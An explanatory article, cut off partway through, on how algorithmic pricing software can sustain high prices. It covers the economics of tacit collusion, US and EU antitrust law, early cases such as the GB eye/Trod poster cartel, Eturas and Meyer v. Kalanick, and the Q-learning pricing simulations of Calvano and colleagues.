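# How algorithmic price coordination moved from speculative harm to litigation

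## How sellers coordinate prices and when the law forbids it

Algorithmic price coordination happens when sellers use software to hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement among them. Pricing software is common. Airlines, ride-hailing apps and large online shops run programs that track demand and rivals' public prices and adjust their own prices often, and many hotels and landlords buy price recommendations from an outside vendor. In the 2010s, lawyers and economists began to warn that such programs might keep prices high, though they had little evidence of it. By 2026, American renters had won settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars in suits over rent-setting software, and a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, had let hotel guests proceed with a price-fixing suit in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026).

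Price coordination predates pricing software. When a market has few sellers, they can sometimes keep prices up without communicating, and US law mostly permits this.

### Why a high price can hold

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each earns 10 a month while both charge a high price. If one shop cuts its price a little, it takes most of the other's customers and earns 18 that month. The other shop then cuts its price too, and from the next month each earns 4, as under ordinary competition. Assume also that a shop that keeps the high price while its rival cuts earns less than 4. In a market that lasted only one month, both shops would cut, because each would earn more by cutting whatever the other did. The high price is therefore supracompetitive, meaning that sellers acting independently in a single round would not reach it.

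What can hold it up is the prospect of later months. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a seller gives to money that arrives one period later. With d = 0.9, a profit of 10 next month counts as 9 today. Keeping the high price for good is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which sums to 10/(1 − d). Cutting is worth 18 now plus 4 in every later month, or 18 + 4d/(1 − d). The high price holds if

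10/(1 − d) ≥ 18 + 4d/(1 − d)

Multiplying by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14d, so d must be at least 8/14, or about 0.571. The 8 is the one-off gain from cutting the price (18 − 10). The 14 is how much more the seller earns in the month of the cut than in a month of the price war that follows (18 − 4).

Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions, without communicating or agreeing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, adds that the threat must be believable, meaning that retaliating must be in the injured shop's own interest once its rival has cut its price. The threat is believable here because a shop that expects its rival to charge the low price does best by charging it too.

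Faster reactions to price cuts can keep prices high. If each shop's monthly discount factor is 0.5, holding the high price is worth 20 and cutting is worth 22, so somebody cuts. Then both shops install software that checks the other's price every day and matches any cut the next morning. A shop that undercuts now gets one day of extra sales instead of a month of them. A monthly discount factor of 0.5 is equivalent to a daily factor of 0.5 to the power 1/30, or about 0.977, which is far above the threshold of 0.571. (The threshold is the same for daily profits, since 10, 18 and 4 are all divided by 30.) The high price therefore holds, even though neither shop has spoken to the other. In this example, any reaction within about 24 days would be fast enough.

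Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same effect in general form. In their simplest case, two sellers with equal costs split the market at the high price and earn nothing in a price war, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If each price stays fixed for several periods, the threshold rises because a seller that undercuts its rival profits for longer before the rival can respond. The US government has used this effect against its suppliers by buying vaccines in bulk, which made each auction more valuable to win and delayed the next chance to retaliate.

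### Where the example falls short

A monthly discount factor of 0.5 is very low. If it reflected interest alone, the rate would be 100% a month. At ordinary interest rates the factor is around 0.99, and the high price in the example holds even when shops react once a month. So faster reactions change the outcome only where something other than interest has already brought sellers close to the threshold, such as a real chance that the market will change by next month.

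The threshold depends partly on the number of sellers. In the simple case of Ivaldi and colleagues, it is 1 − 1/n for n sellers, which gives 0.5 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. With more sellers, each has a smaller share of the high-price profit to protect and more customers to steal. Easy entry also undoes collusion, because newcomers compete the profit away whatever the incumbents do. Swings in demand make collusion harder, because a price cut is most profitable when demand is at its peak. Software can strengthen this incentive by improving demand forecasts. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker found in 2019 that better forecasts make sellers keener to undercut in periods when buyers seem willing to pay most. The Third Circuit cites this result as a counterweight to the more alarming literature.

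Coordination is also harder when sellers cannot see each other's prices. A seller whose sales fall cannot tell whether a rival secretly cut its price or demand was weak, so to deter cheating it must sometimes start a price war when no one has cheated. A program that reads rivals' websites removes this doubt when prices are public, but someone has to supply the data when they are private.

Algorithms can make some of these conditions more favorable to collusion and others less. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion*, from a 2017 meeting at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, identifies greater transparency and more frequent interaction as changes that could make markets more prone to collusion. A table from the same project, which Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017) reproduce, also lists two effects of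 algorithms that make collusion less likely, innovation and cost differences between firms. It lists the effect on barriers to entry as ambiguous.

The largest gap in the example is that it does not explain how the two shops come to charge the high price. At a daily factor of 0.977, the high price can last, but so can the low price and many prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists can use theory to list the possible outcomes but not to predict which one will arise. Sellers might settle on a price by talking, by taking advice from the same source, or by trial and error. Buyers pay the same in each case, but under US antitrust law, how the sellers settled on the price determines whether anyone has done something illegal.

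### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination . . . , or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have long read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement and that it was unreasonable. Customers can sue for three times their loss.

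To find an agreement, courts look for what the Third Circuit, quoting earlier cases, calls a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". This does not require a signed paper or even a conversation. Two shops that match the prices they see in each other's windows have made no such commitment. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court repeated the settled rule that it is "not in itself unlawful".

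Judge Richard Posner defended that rule in the Seventh Circuit's *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015). He argued that if sellers in a small market could not legally charge the price that they all find most profitable, they would need some other price, perhaps their costs plus a "reasonable" return. Antitrust law would then resemble the price regulation of public utilities, which has largely been abolished. A newcomer who simply charged the going rate would also be breaking the law, which might keep newcomers out. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, disagrees and argued in a 2013 book that tacit collusion should count as a violation. Posner did not dispute that tacit collusion can cost buyers money, and his objection is mostly about the remedy. That objection is perhaps weaker when a program sets the price, because a court could examine the pricing rule and order a change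 to it. But under Section 1, the rule for tacit collusion is the same whether or not sellers use software.

Once a court finds an agreement, it must decide how closely to examine the effects. Under the rule of reason, which covers most restraints, the court studies the market and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Under the per se rule, the practice is illegal without proof of its effects. The standard example is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, which is illegal even if the parties sometimes departed from the agreed price.

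Competitors can also fix prices through a common partner, such as a supplier or an agent. In this arrangement, called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the partner is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. An agreement among the competitors forms the rim, and a per se violation requires that agreement. Suppose ten hotels hire the same consultant. If each follows the consultant's price on the understanding that the others will too, their agreement forms a rim. If none of them knows or cares what the others do, they have only separate contracts with the consultant, which a court would generally judge under the rule of reason. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a pricing program can play the consultant's role when it collects data from all the firms that use it and passes the information back to each.

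Sharing information is not a per se violation either, but it can help support an inference that the competitors agreed on prices, especially when the information is current and confidential.

### What a plaintiff has to show, and when

Price-fixers seldom leave a written record, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence. They begin with parallel conduct, meaning similar behaviour by rivals, and add "plus factors", which are further facts that make an agreement a plausible explanation. The Third Circuit lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two may prove little. The two shops in the example would both profit from high prices, and each passes up the chance to undercut the other, even though they have no agreement.

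The first test is the motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end the suit before the plaintiffs get access to internal documents. The judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. In the 2007 case, telephone and internet customers sued the regional companies that had inherited AT&T's local networks. The customers inferred a conspiracy because the companies had stayed out of each other's territories and resisted new entrants in their own. The US Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because lawful self-interest could explain the same behaviour.

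The US Supreme Court required "enough factual matter (taken as true) to suggest that an agreement was made". Under this plausibility standard, the alleged facts must give reason to expect that discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, will turn up evidence of an agreement, but they need not show that one is probable. Neither a bare assertion of conspiracy nor parallel conduct alone is enough. Both sides in the case accepted that it would be enough if several competitors made a complex and unprecedented change in pricing structure at the same moment, with no visible reason other than an agreement. The court was concerned about the expense of discovery in antitrust cases, which can lead a company to settle a weak claim. The standard requires plaintiffs to describe a suspected agreement before they can use discovery to get evidence from the companies, which is difficult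 when the agreement may run through a vendor's confidential software.

A complaint can pass this test and the case can still fail later, as the text-messaging suit did. The complaint alleged that four carriers with 90% of the US market had exchanged price information through a trade association, abruptly switched to a uniform pricing structure, and raised prices while their costs fell. The Seventh Circuit found the claim plausible in 2010. In three years of discovery, the plaintiffs' best find was an email in which a T-Mobile manager called a price increase "colusive" [sic]. Judge Posner read the email as criticism of following rivals' prices, which is legal. T-Mobile had charged 5 cents a message less than Sprint for most of the period, and the price rises came well after the association's meetings. The carriers won without a trial because the evidence was as consistent with independent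 decisions as with a conspiracy.

European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids both anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without concluding an agreement. *Algorithms and Competition* (Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt, 2019), a joint study by the French and German competition authorities, explains that a violation still requires some kind of communication and that firms keep the right to adapt intelligently to what they see or expect their rivals to do. The communication can pass through a third party. In *Eturas* and *VM Remonts*, both decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2016, a firm's liability depended largely on whether it knew of the third party's anticompetitive acts or could reasonably have foreseen them.

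### Three ways that software can be involved

The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt sort the possible cases by how much the sellers themselves have done to coordinate prices, and most of the later debate follows the same division.

Sellers may agree on prices and use software to apply them or check for cheating, which it may do faster than any employee could. This is the easy case legally, because the agreement exists before the program starts running.

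Competitors may instead share a vendor, without ever contacting one another. The vendor may pool non-public data from several competitors, such as prices or occupancy figures, and use it to recommend a price to each. The French and German authorities distinguish this alignment through data from alignment through code, where the vendor gives competitors the same method for turning data into prices. Either might let sellers find a common high price without talking. In the United States, the dispute is then over the "rim", the link between the sellers: whether they merely bought the same product, or each relied on the others to follow its recommendations.

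Finally, in autonomous algorithmic collusion, separate programs may reach high prices by themselves, with no shared vendor and no instruction to do so. The programs might learn by trial and error, for instance by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. If they reach the same result as the two shops, there may be no meeting of minds for Section 1 to prohibit, and under EU law, only observing and reacting to public prices might count as intelligent adaptation. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt describe a disagreement over when a company is liable for a program that coordinates illegally. Some scholars would treat the program like an employee and hold the company liable simply for using it. Others would hold the company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen the result.

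## Warnings and first cases, 2011 to 2017

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. The cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) explains how two sellers' pricing rules drove the book's price that high. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. The reported figures fit this rule, since ten rounds take bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million on the first day to roughly its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Nobody recorded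 the starting price, but from $100 the climb to that peak would have taken about 52 rounds. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. Bordeebook probably had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a markup to cover the cost. Neither program limited how high its price could go. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the two factors would have multiplied to slightly less than 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

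The two programs interacted but did not collude, because no threat of retaliation held the price up. Profnath undercut bordeebook every day, and bordeebook never retaliated. Neither seller could expect to sell a textbook for millions of dollars. The episode shows that two simple programs can produce a price that neither owner chose, and that the owners may not notice for weeks.

Between 2010 and 2014, hardly anyone wrote about pricing software as a means of collusion. The press mostly treated it as a source of funny mistakes. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, relayed a Financial Times report about tools that could keep a seller's price, for example, $1 below its rivals', and retold the story of the book on flies. But the conduct behind two cases that lawyers would later discuss had already begun. In 2009, Lithuanian travel agencies were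 using a booking system that capped their discounts, and four days before the book's price peaked, a British poster company switched on software that would stop it from undercutting a rival.

### The airline precedent

US enforcers had dealt with price coordination by computer once before. In the early 1990s, airlines sent their fares to a jointly owned clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents' computer systems. A fare could carry coded footnotes and a "first ticket date", before which nobody could buy it.

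The US Department of Justice sued the clearing house and eight airlines in December 1992. It alleged that an airline would post a fare increase with a first ticket date some weeks away and wait to see whether its rivals posted the same increase. If they did not, it could withdraw or change the increase. No passenger could buy the fare before that date, so the airline lost almost nothing by proposing it. Airlines could also use the footnotes to link routes. An airline that disliked a rival's low fare on one route could cut its own fare on a route that mattered to the rival, and mark both fares to suggest a trade.

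The airlines settled in 1993 and 1994 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop most advance announcements of this kind. In this case, people still chose the fares and used the computers only to send messages.

### Posters on Amazon

The British poster case is the best documented of the early cases because one of the two companies reported itself and handed over its emails. GB eye, a Sheffield company, produced licensed sport and entertainment posters and sold them to retailers, including Trod, an online seller in Birmingham. In 2010 GB eye also started selling directly on Amazon's UK site, where it undercut its own customers, and Trod complained. The CMA (2016), the UK's competition regulator, reconstructed what followed.

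In March 2011 an employee of GB eye tried to placate Trod by competing less aggressively on some prices. Monday orders fell from 416 to 231 in a week. He then agreed with a senior employee of Trod that neither company would undercut the other, and told his colleagues that the plan was to "put prices up and share the sales". A trial on 30 products went well, but GB eye had about 16,000 Amazon listings, too many to reprice by hand every day. The employee bought repricing software after learning from his contact at Trod that it could do this.

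GB eye's program normally undercut the cheapest competing seller by 25 pence. The employee entered Trod's seller number into one of the program's rules, so that it would match Trod's price instead whenever Trod was the cheapest. If Trod charged £3.99 for a poster and nobody charged less, GB eye would charge £3.99 too. If a third seller charged £3.75, the deal still allowed GB eye to undercut both that seller and Trod. Trod used a different program, which checked prices every 15 minutes. Trod put GB eye on that program's "ignore list" of sellers it would not try to undercut. On 14 April 2011, the day GB eye's program went live, the employee reported that the two companies had the same price on 99% of listings.

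The software made the deal practical on thousands of products, but the two companies still had to keep talking. Two weeks after the launch, GB eye's matching rule malfunctioned and raised some prices to its preset maximum. In September 2012 the GB eye employee asked Trod several times whether it had turned off its ignore function. Later that month Trod found that GB eye was undercutting it on nearly all posters, assumed GB eye's software was broken, and took GB eye off its ignore list until the software was fixed.

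The deal lasted until at least July 2015, when GB eye applied for leniency. The CMA fined Trod £163,371 and gave GB eye immunity, according to its announcement. Trod's managing director undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years, as the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016) reports. GB eye's software supplier had helped to configure the matching rule. The CMA considered investigating the supplier but decided this was not a priority. The case therefore left open whether a vendor could be liable for how its customers used its program.

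American prosecutors were investigating the same trade. David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters on Amazon's US site. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), he and people at rival firms discussed the prices of certain posters and agreed to fix them from about September 2013 to January 2014. They then agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms so that their prices would change together, and Topkins wrote the code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The software was an ordinary commercial product that collected competitors' prices and applied the seller's rules.

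In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), the two sides agreed that the case affected only $575,000 in sales. Topkins accepted a recommended fine of $20,000, the lowest the sentencing guidelines allowed, and promised to cooperate with the investigation. A grand jury indicted Trod that August. PYMNTS reported that the company pleaded guilty to fixing poster prices over the same months. Trod's administrators agreed to a fine of $50,000, according to Digital Business Lawyer (2017).

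Topkins was the U.S. Department of Justice's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce. In the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, antitrust chief Bill Baer promised to pursue such conduct whether "in a smoke-filled room or over the Internet using complex pricing algorithms". But neither of the cases over poster sales depended on a complex algorithm or required new law. People had agreed on prices before they configured the software, and prosecutors could prove it from what those people wrote and admitted.

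### One platform, many sellers

Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran an online booking system that many travel agencies used to sell package holidays on their own websites. The EU's Court of Justice set out the facts in its January 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. On 25 August 2009, the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency and asked it to vote on lowering the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent a notice through the internal mailbox to at least two agencies. The notice said that from 2 pm that day the system would cut any discount above 3% to 3%. It said this would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

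The agencies did not have to communicate with each other for Lithuania's competition authority to infer an agreement. It reasoned that an agency that saw the notice and did not object could assume that the others would also keep to 3%. It found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part. Some agencies replied that they had never read the notice, and a few had made no sales through the system.

The Court of Justice based its answer on what each agency knew. Neither the sending of the notice nor the technical cap was enough by itself to prove that an agency had read the notice, but a national court could infer knowledge if other evidence supported it. An agency that did know about the notice would count as a participant unless it distanced itself, reported the practice to the authorities or offered other evidence, such as regular discounts above the cap. The court accepted that a clear objection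 to the system's administrator might be enough to distance an agency, since it could not know who else had received the notice. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court applied this guidance to the agencies later that year (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017).

In the United States, Spencer Meyer, an Uber customer from Connecticut, sued the company's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in December 2015, arguing that Uber's drivers had fixed prices among themselves. Uber maintained that its drivers were independent businesses, but its algorithm set every fare and could raise fares at busy times to as much as ten times the standard rate. Meyer argued that each driver had accepted Uber's terms knowing that all the others had to charge the same fares, so none had to fear being undercut. This shared understanding would be the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the agreement that connects the competitors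 to one another.

Kalanick answered that each driver contracted only with Uber and had a good independent reason to do so, since Uber found passengers and processed payments. He called a conspiracy among hundreds of thousands of drivers across the country "wildly implausible".

Judge Jed Rakoff (2016), in *Opinion and Order*, refused to dismiss the suit. He relied on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema operator had sent competing film distributors a letter that set out price terms and named all of them as addressees. The US Supreme Court held that each distributor joined a conspiracy when it accepted the terms, because it knew that the plan depended on the others. Rakoff reasoned that the large number of drivers did not rule out a conspiracy, because a smartphone app could put the same invitation to all of them. He also gave some weight to an allegation that drivers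 in New York had jointly bargained with Uber for higher fares in September 2014.

At that stage Rakoff had to accept Meyer's allegations as true, and it is unclear whether Meyer could have proved them later. A driver might have signed up to get passengers without considering other drivers' fares. No court decided this question, because Uber joined the case and moved it to private arbitration. The arbitrator ruled for Uber in February 2020. Meyer asked Rakoff to set aside the award, partly because the arbitrator had said at the hearing that he would need security if he ruled against Uber. Rakoff (2020) decided in *Memorandum and Order* that the remark was a joke and let the award stand.

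### The warnings

By the time Rakoff ruled, legal scholars had begun to worry about price coordination without any agreement. Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, circulated *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* in 2015 and published it the next year. He used the term "robo-seller" for a program that gathers market data and sets prices with little human involvement. Mehra argued that such programs answer price cuts faster than people can and are more consistent, because they lack the human tendency to choose a quick gain over a larger one later. He was concerned that robo-sellers might reach the same prices as a cartel without leaving any evidence of the agreement that Section 1 requires.

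In a 2015 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion*, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee divided algorithmic collusion into four scenarios, which they developed in their book *Virtual Competition* (2016). The cases known by 2017 match only two of these scenarios.

| Scenario | What people do | What the software does | Cases by 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
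| Messenger | Agree on prices | Applies the agreement and can watch for cheating | Topkins; Trod and GB eye |
| Hub and spoke | Use the same provider as their competitors | Sets or limits prices for many sellers at once | Eturas; Uber, as Meyer alleged |
| Predictable agent | Each program their own software to react to rivals in a foreseeable way | Follows price increases and answers cuts | None |
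| Autonomous machine | Tell the software only to maximise profit | Learns by experiment, and may find that high prices pay | None |

The law becomes less helpful with each row of the table. In the first two, a court can still look for an agreement between people. The two shops in the earlier example, which match each other's price cuts every morning, are predictable agents. They have no agreement, but Ezrachi and Stucke thought that enforcers might look at why a company designed its program as it did, and act if the company meant to make the market easier to coordinate. With an autonomous machine there may be no such intention to find, because the owner only set profit as the goal and the program found the pricing strategy itself.

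The boldest claim in these years came from an economic model in Bruno Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2015). In the model, two firms commit to their pricing programs for a time, and each can eventually work out how the other's program behaves. A firm that has decoded its rival's program, and knows it will stay in place for a while, can install a program that rewards the rival for raising its price. Once the rival works this out, raising its price is its best response. Salcedo proved that under certain conditions every equilibrium gives the firms nearly monopoly profits. Collusion is therefore unavoidable in his model, whereas in ordinary theory it is only one of many possible outcomes. The result depends heavily on the assumption that firms can decode each other's software, and Salcedo had no evidence that real sellers could.

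By 2017 the subject had reached the competition authorities. That May, an issue of a journal from Competition Policy International (2017) included articles by Stucke and Ezrachi and by Michal Gal, who examined how algorithms affect the ability to coordinate. In June the OECD held the roundtable described earlier. Its background note, *Algorithms and Collusion*, by Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyesö, sorted algorithms by what they do for colluding firms. Monitoring algorithms track rivals' prices to detect departures from an agreement. Parallel algorithms make prices move together, for example because all the firms follow a leader or use the same program. Signalling algorithms propose price increases and check for a response, much as the airlines had done by hand. Self-learning algorithms may arrive at high prices without anyone planning it.

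The OECD found this last group, which could produce the effects of a cartel without an agreement, the hardest to deal with. It discussed whether the law should define "agreement" more broadly and whether governments could regulate the design of algorithms. But it advised caution, because it thought too much intervention and too little could both do harm, and nobody could yet say how likely the problem was.

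### "A guy named Bob"

In May 2017, two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, gave speeches on pricing algorithms. On 22 May, Terrell McSweeny (2017) told an audience in Oxford that algorithms might make overt collusion more effective, help firms coordinate without a traditional agreement, and let sellers charge some groups of customers more. The next evening, the commission's acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen (2017), called some of the concerns "a bit alarmist" in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* and gave the book *Virtual Competition* as an example.

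Ohlhausen started with the example of three petrol stations in a desert town in 1970, long before any of them could have used software. Every Monday at six in the morning, one owner climbs a ladder and raises the price on his sign by five cents. At ten he lowers it again. If the other two eventually follow him and all three keep the higher price, they have broken no law. Her reason, close to Judge Posner's in the text-messaging case, was that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore prices it can see. This arrangement works because the stations sell an identical product in many small transactions, there are only three of them, and everyone can read the signs. She argued that such arrangements are fragile and generally collapse if any of these conditions is missing.

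She then compared a firm that uses an algorithm to follow its rivals' prices to a station owner who buys binoculars to read the signs from his office. Binoculars may make tacit collusion easier, and the government could consider that when it reviews a merger, but nobody would ban them. She argued that executives who use algorithms to send each other secret signals are still reaching an agreement, and that the means of communication makes no legal difference.

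The third possibility was a vendor that receives confidential pricing strategies from several competitors and programs its algorithm to maximise prices across the industry. In this case, she suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Competitors are not allowed to send Bob their confidential strategies and have him tell them all what to charge. If it is wrong for Bob to do this, she said, it is probably wrong for an algorithm too.

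The comparison was meant to reassure people who feared that software would put price-fixing beyond the reach of the law. Courts had dealt with defendants like Bob before, so they would not need a new doctrine. But the comparison also implied that a vendor that pooled confidential data was probably breaking the law, which made it useful to plaintiffs. *What About Bob?* (Ohlhausen et al., 2024) called it a widely cited standard, and a court would use it in one of the lawsuits over hotel software.

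Some of her reassurance was weaker than it sounded. She said that the court in the airline case had little trouble understanding the legal implications, but the case ended in settlements, without a ruling on whether the airlines had an agreement. On secret cartels, she pointed to the Department of Justice's leniency programme, which rewards the first conspirator to confess and does not depend on outside detection. GB eye's confession to the British regulator shows that such a programme can work against a cartel that uses software. But someone has to know that there is something to confess, and the owner of a program that had learned to keep prices high might not know.

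Ohlhausen did not discuss programs that learn. By her reasoning, a company that independently bought one would be like the man with the binoculars, and its high prices would be lawful. How much this mattered depended on whether programs could learn to collude, which several economists and computer scientists thought unlikely.

### The case for doubt

In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, and Steven Tadelis, a Berkeley economist who had worked for eBay and Amazon, criticised the legal literature, mainly for confusing how sellers reach a high price with how they maintain it. Fast software helps sellers maintain a high price but not reach one, because they still have to settle on one of the many prices that could last and on how to respond when somebody deviates. Companies usually do this by talking, which is why cartels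 meet even though their members risk prison.

Laboratory experiments supported this view. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004) that people playing competing firms, without being able to talk, sometimes colluded when there were two of them but essentially never when there were four or more. If people who understand the game and can guess at each other's thinking mostly fail, there is little reason to expect separate programs to succeed. The poster case also supported this view, because Trod and GB eye both wanted higher prices and had working software, yet their employees were still emailing each other a year and a half later to keep the prices aligned.

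In *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion* (2017), Ashwin Ittoo and Nicolas Petit examined the learning methods themselves, particularly Q-learning, the trial-and-error method introduced earlier. They saw several technical obstacles. The size of the problem is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose a program chooses among ten prices based on the last prices that it and one rival charged. There are 100 situations with ten actions in each, so the program has 1,000 values to estimate. If it changes its price every 15 minutes, like Trod's software, it needs at least ten days to try every action once in every situation, and it has to try most of them many times. With four rivals, there are 100,000 situations and a million values, and trying each action once takes more than 28 years.

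A second obstacle is that the market keeps changing as the program learns. The proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same range of consequences. But when the rival is learning too, a price cut that raised profits last week may start a price war this week. Each program also has to charge random prices sometimes to learn, and its rival cannot distinguish these experiments from attempts to take its customers.

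Ulrich Schwalbe brought the economic and technical arguments together in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018). He observed that legal scholars tended to assume algorithmic collusion was easy, while research in computer science and experimental economics suggested it was rather difficult, especially with more than two firms and no communication. He accepted that programs might learn to communicate, since some had done so in simple research settings. But nobody had found algorithms colluding autonomously in a real market, and he advised competition authorities to use their limited resources on more pressing problems, such as the conduct of dominant online platforms.

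The sceptics were right that every case the authorities had proved by then involved people who had made an agreement or knowingly gone along with one. But the absence of autonomous cases is weaker support for their view than it looks. The poster cartel came to light in Britain because GB eye confessed, and the Lithuanian authority opened its investigation after one of the agencies informed it. Autonomous collusion would have no informer, and since it was probably legal, enforcers had little reason to look for it.

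The sceptics' other arguments were also inconclusive. Volunteers in a laboratory play perhaps a few dozen rounds, while a program can play millions. Slow learning is a serious problem for a program that has to experiment on real customers, but much less so for one that a company has already trained in a simulated market. Most of their technical points concerned how hard the task was for the methods of the time, which researchers could measure without waiting for a court case. From 2018, economists did so by letting Q-learning programs compete in simulated markets.

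## Simulations of self-learning pricing programs, 2018 to 2022

Four economists at the University of Bologna changed the academic debate with a working paper in December 2018. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), reported that Q-learning programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices high without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other usually cut its own in response, and both then returned to the high price. Sceptics had thought that separate programs would find this very hard to learn.

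### Earlier simulations

Computer scientists had been running pricing programs against each other since the 1990s. Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart simulated markets of "pricebots" in 1999, and Gerald Tesauro and Kephart published a study of pricing by Q-learning in 2002. Prices in this early work sometimes stayed above the competitive level. But Calvano and colleagues noted in their working paper that the seller with lower costs earned less than its rival, which made the results hard to interpret.

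In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak studied Q-learning programs that chose how much to produce, with lower output leading to a higher price. The programs held output down and earned well above the competitive profit, which Waltman and Kaymak called collusion. However, output fell even further when the programs had no memory or were set to maximize only current profit. A program without memory cannot retaliate, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter one that ignores future profit, so these programs' high prices probably came from a failure to learn rather than from mutual deterrence.

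### The market and the programs

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers with similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Each customer buys one of the products or nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 0.25 determines how readily customers switch between products (a smaller number makes switching more likely). The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. The first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

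Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculated in *Artificial Collusion* that the sellers would charge about 1.47 in a single round of competition and earn 0.2229 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.3375 on each. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% at the competitive price to about 27% at the monopoly price.

The two programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. In each period they set prices simultaneously, and each then observes both prices and its own profit. A program starts with no information about demand or its rival's behavior. It defines its situation by the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It keeps one estimate for each of the 15 prices it could choose in each situation, or 3,375 estimates in total.

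Each estimate, written Q(s,a), is the long-run value of charging price a in situation s. After every period, the program updates the one estimate it has just tried:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[profit + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate in that situation. The discount factor δ, which the first section called d, is 0.95. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one new experience moves the estimate.

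Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.25, and the best estimate in the new situation is 5.2. Based on this latest experience, the value is 0.25 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.19. The program moves its estimate 15% of the way from 5 to 5.19, which gives 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 5.19 = 5.0285. Earning the competitive profit forever would be worth 0.2229/0.05, or about 4.46, and earning the monopoly profit forever would be worth 6.75.

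If the program always chose the price with the highest estimate, it might never find a better one. It therefore picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the program picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and usually ran 1,000 sessions with each. They considered a session finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods. No theorem guarantees that this will happen when both programs are learning, but it did in nearly all sessions. It took about 400,000 periods when the programs experimented little and several million when they experimented a lot.

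### The profit-gain index

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from competition to monopoly:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

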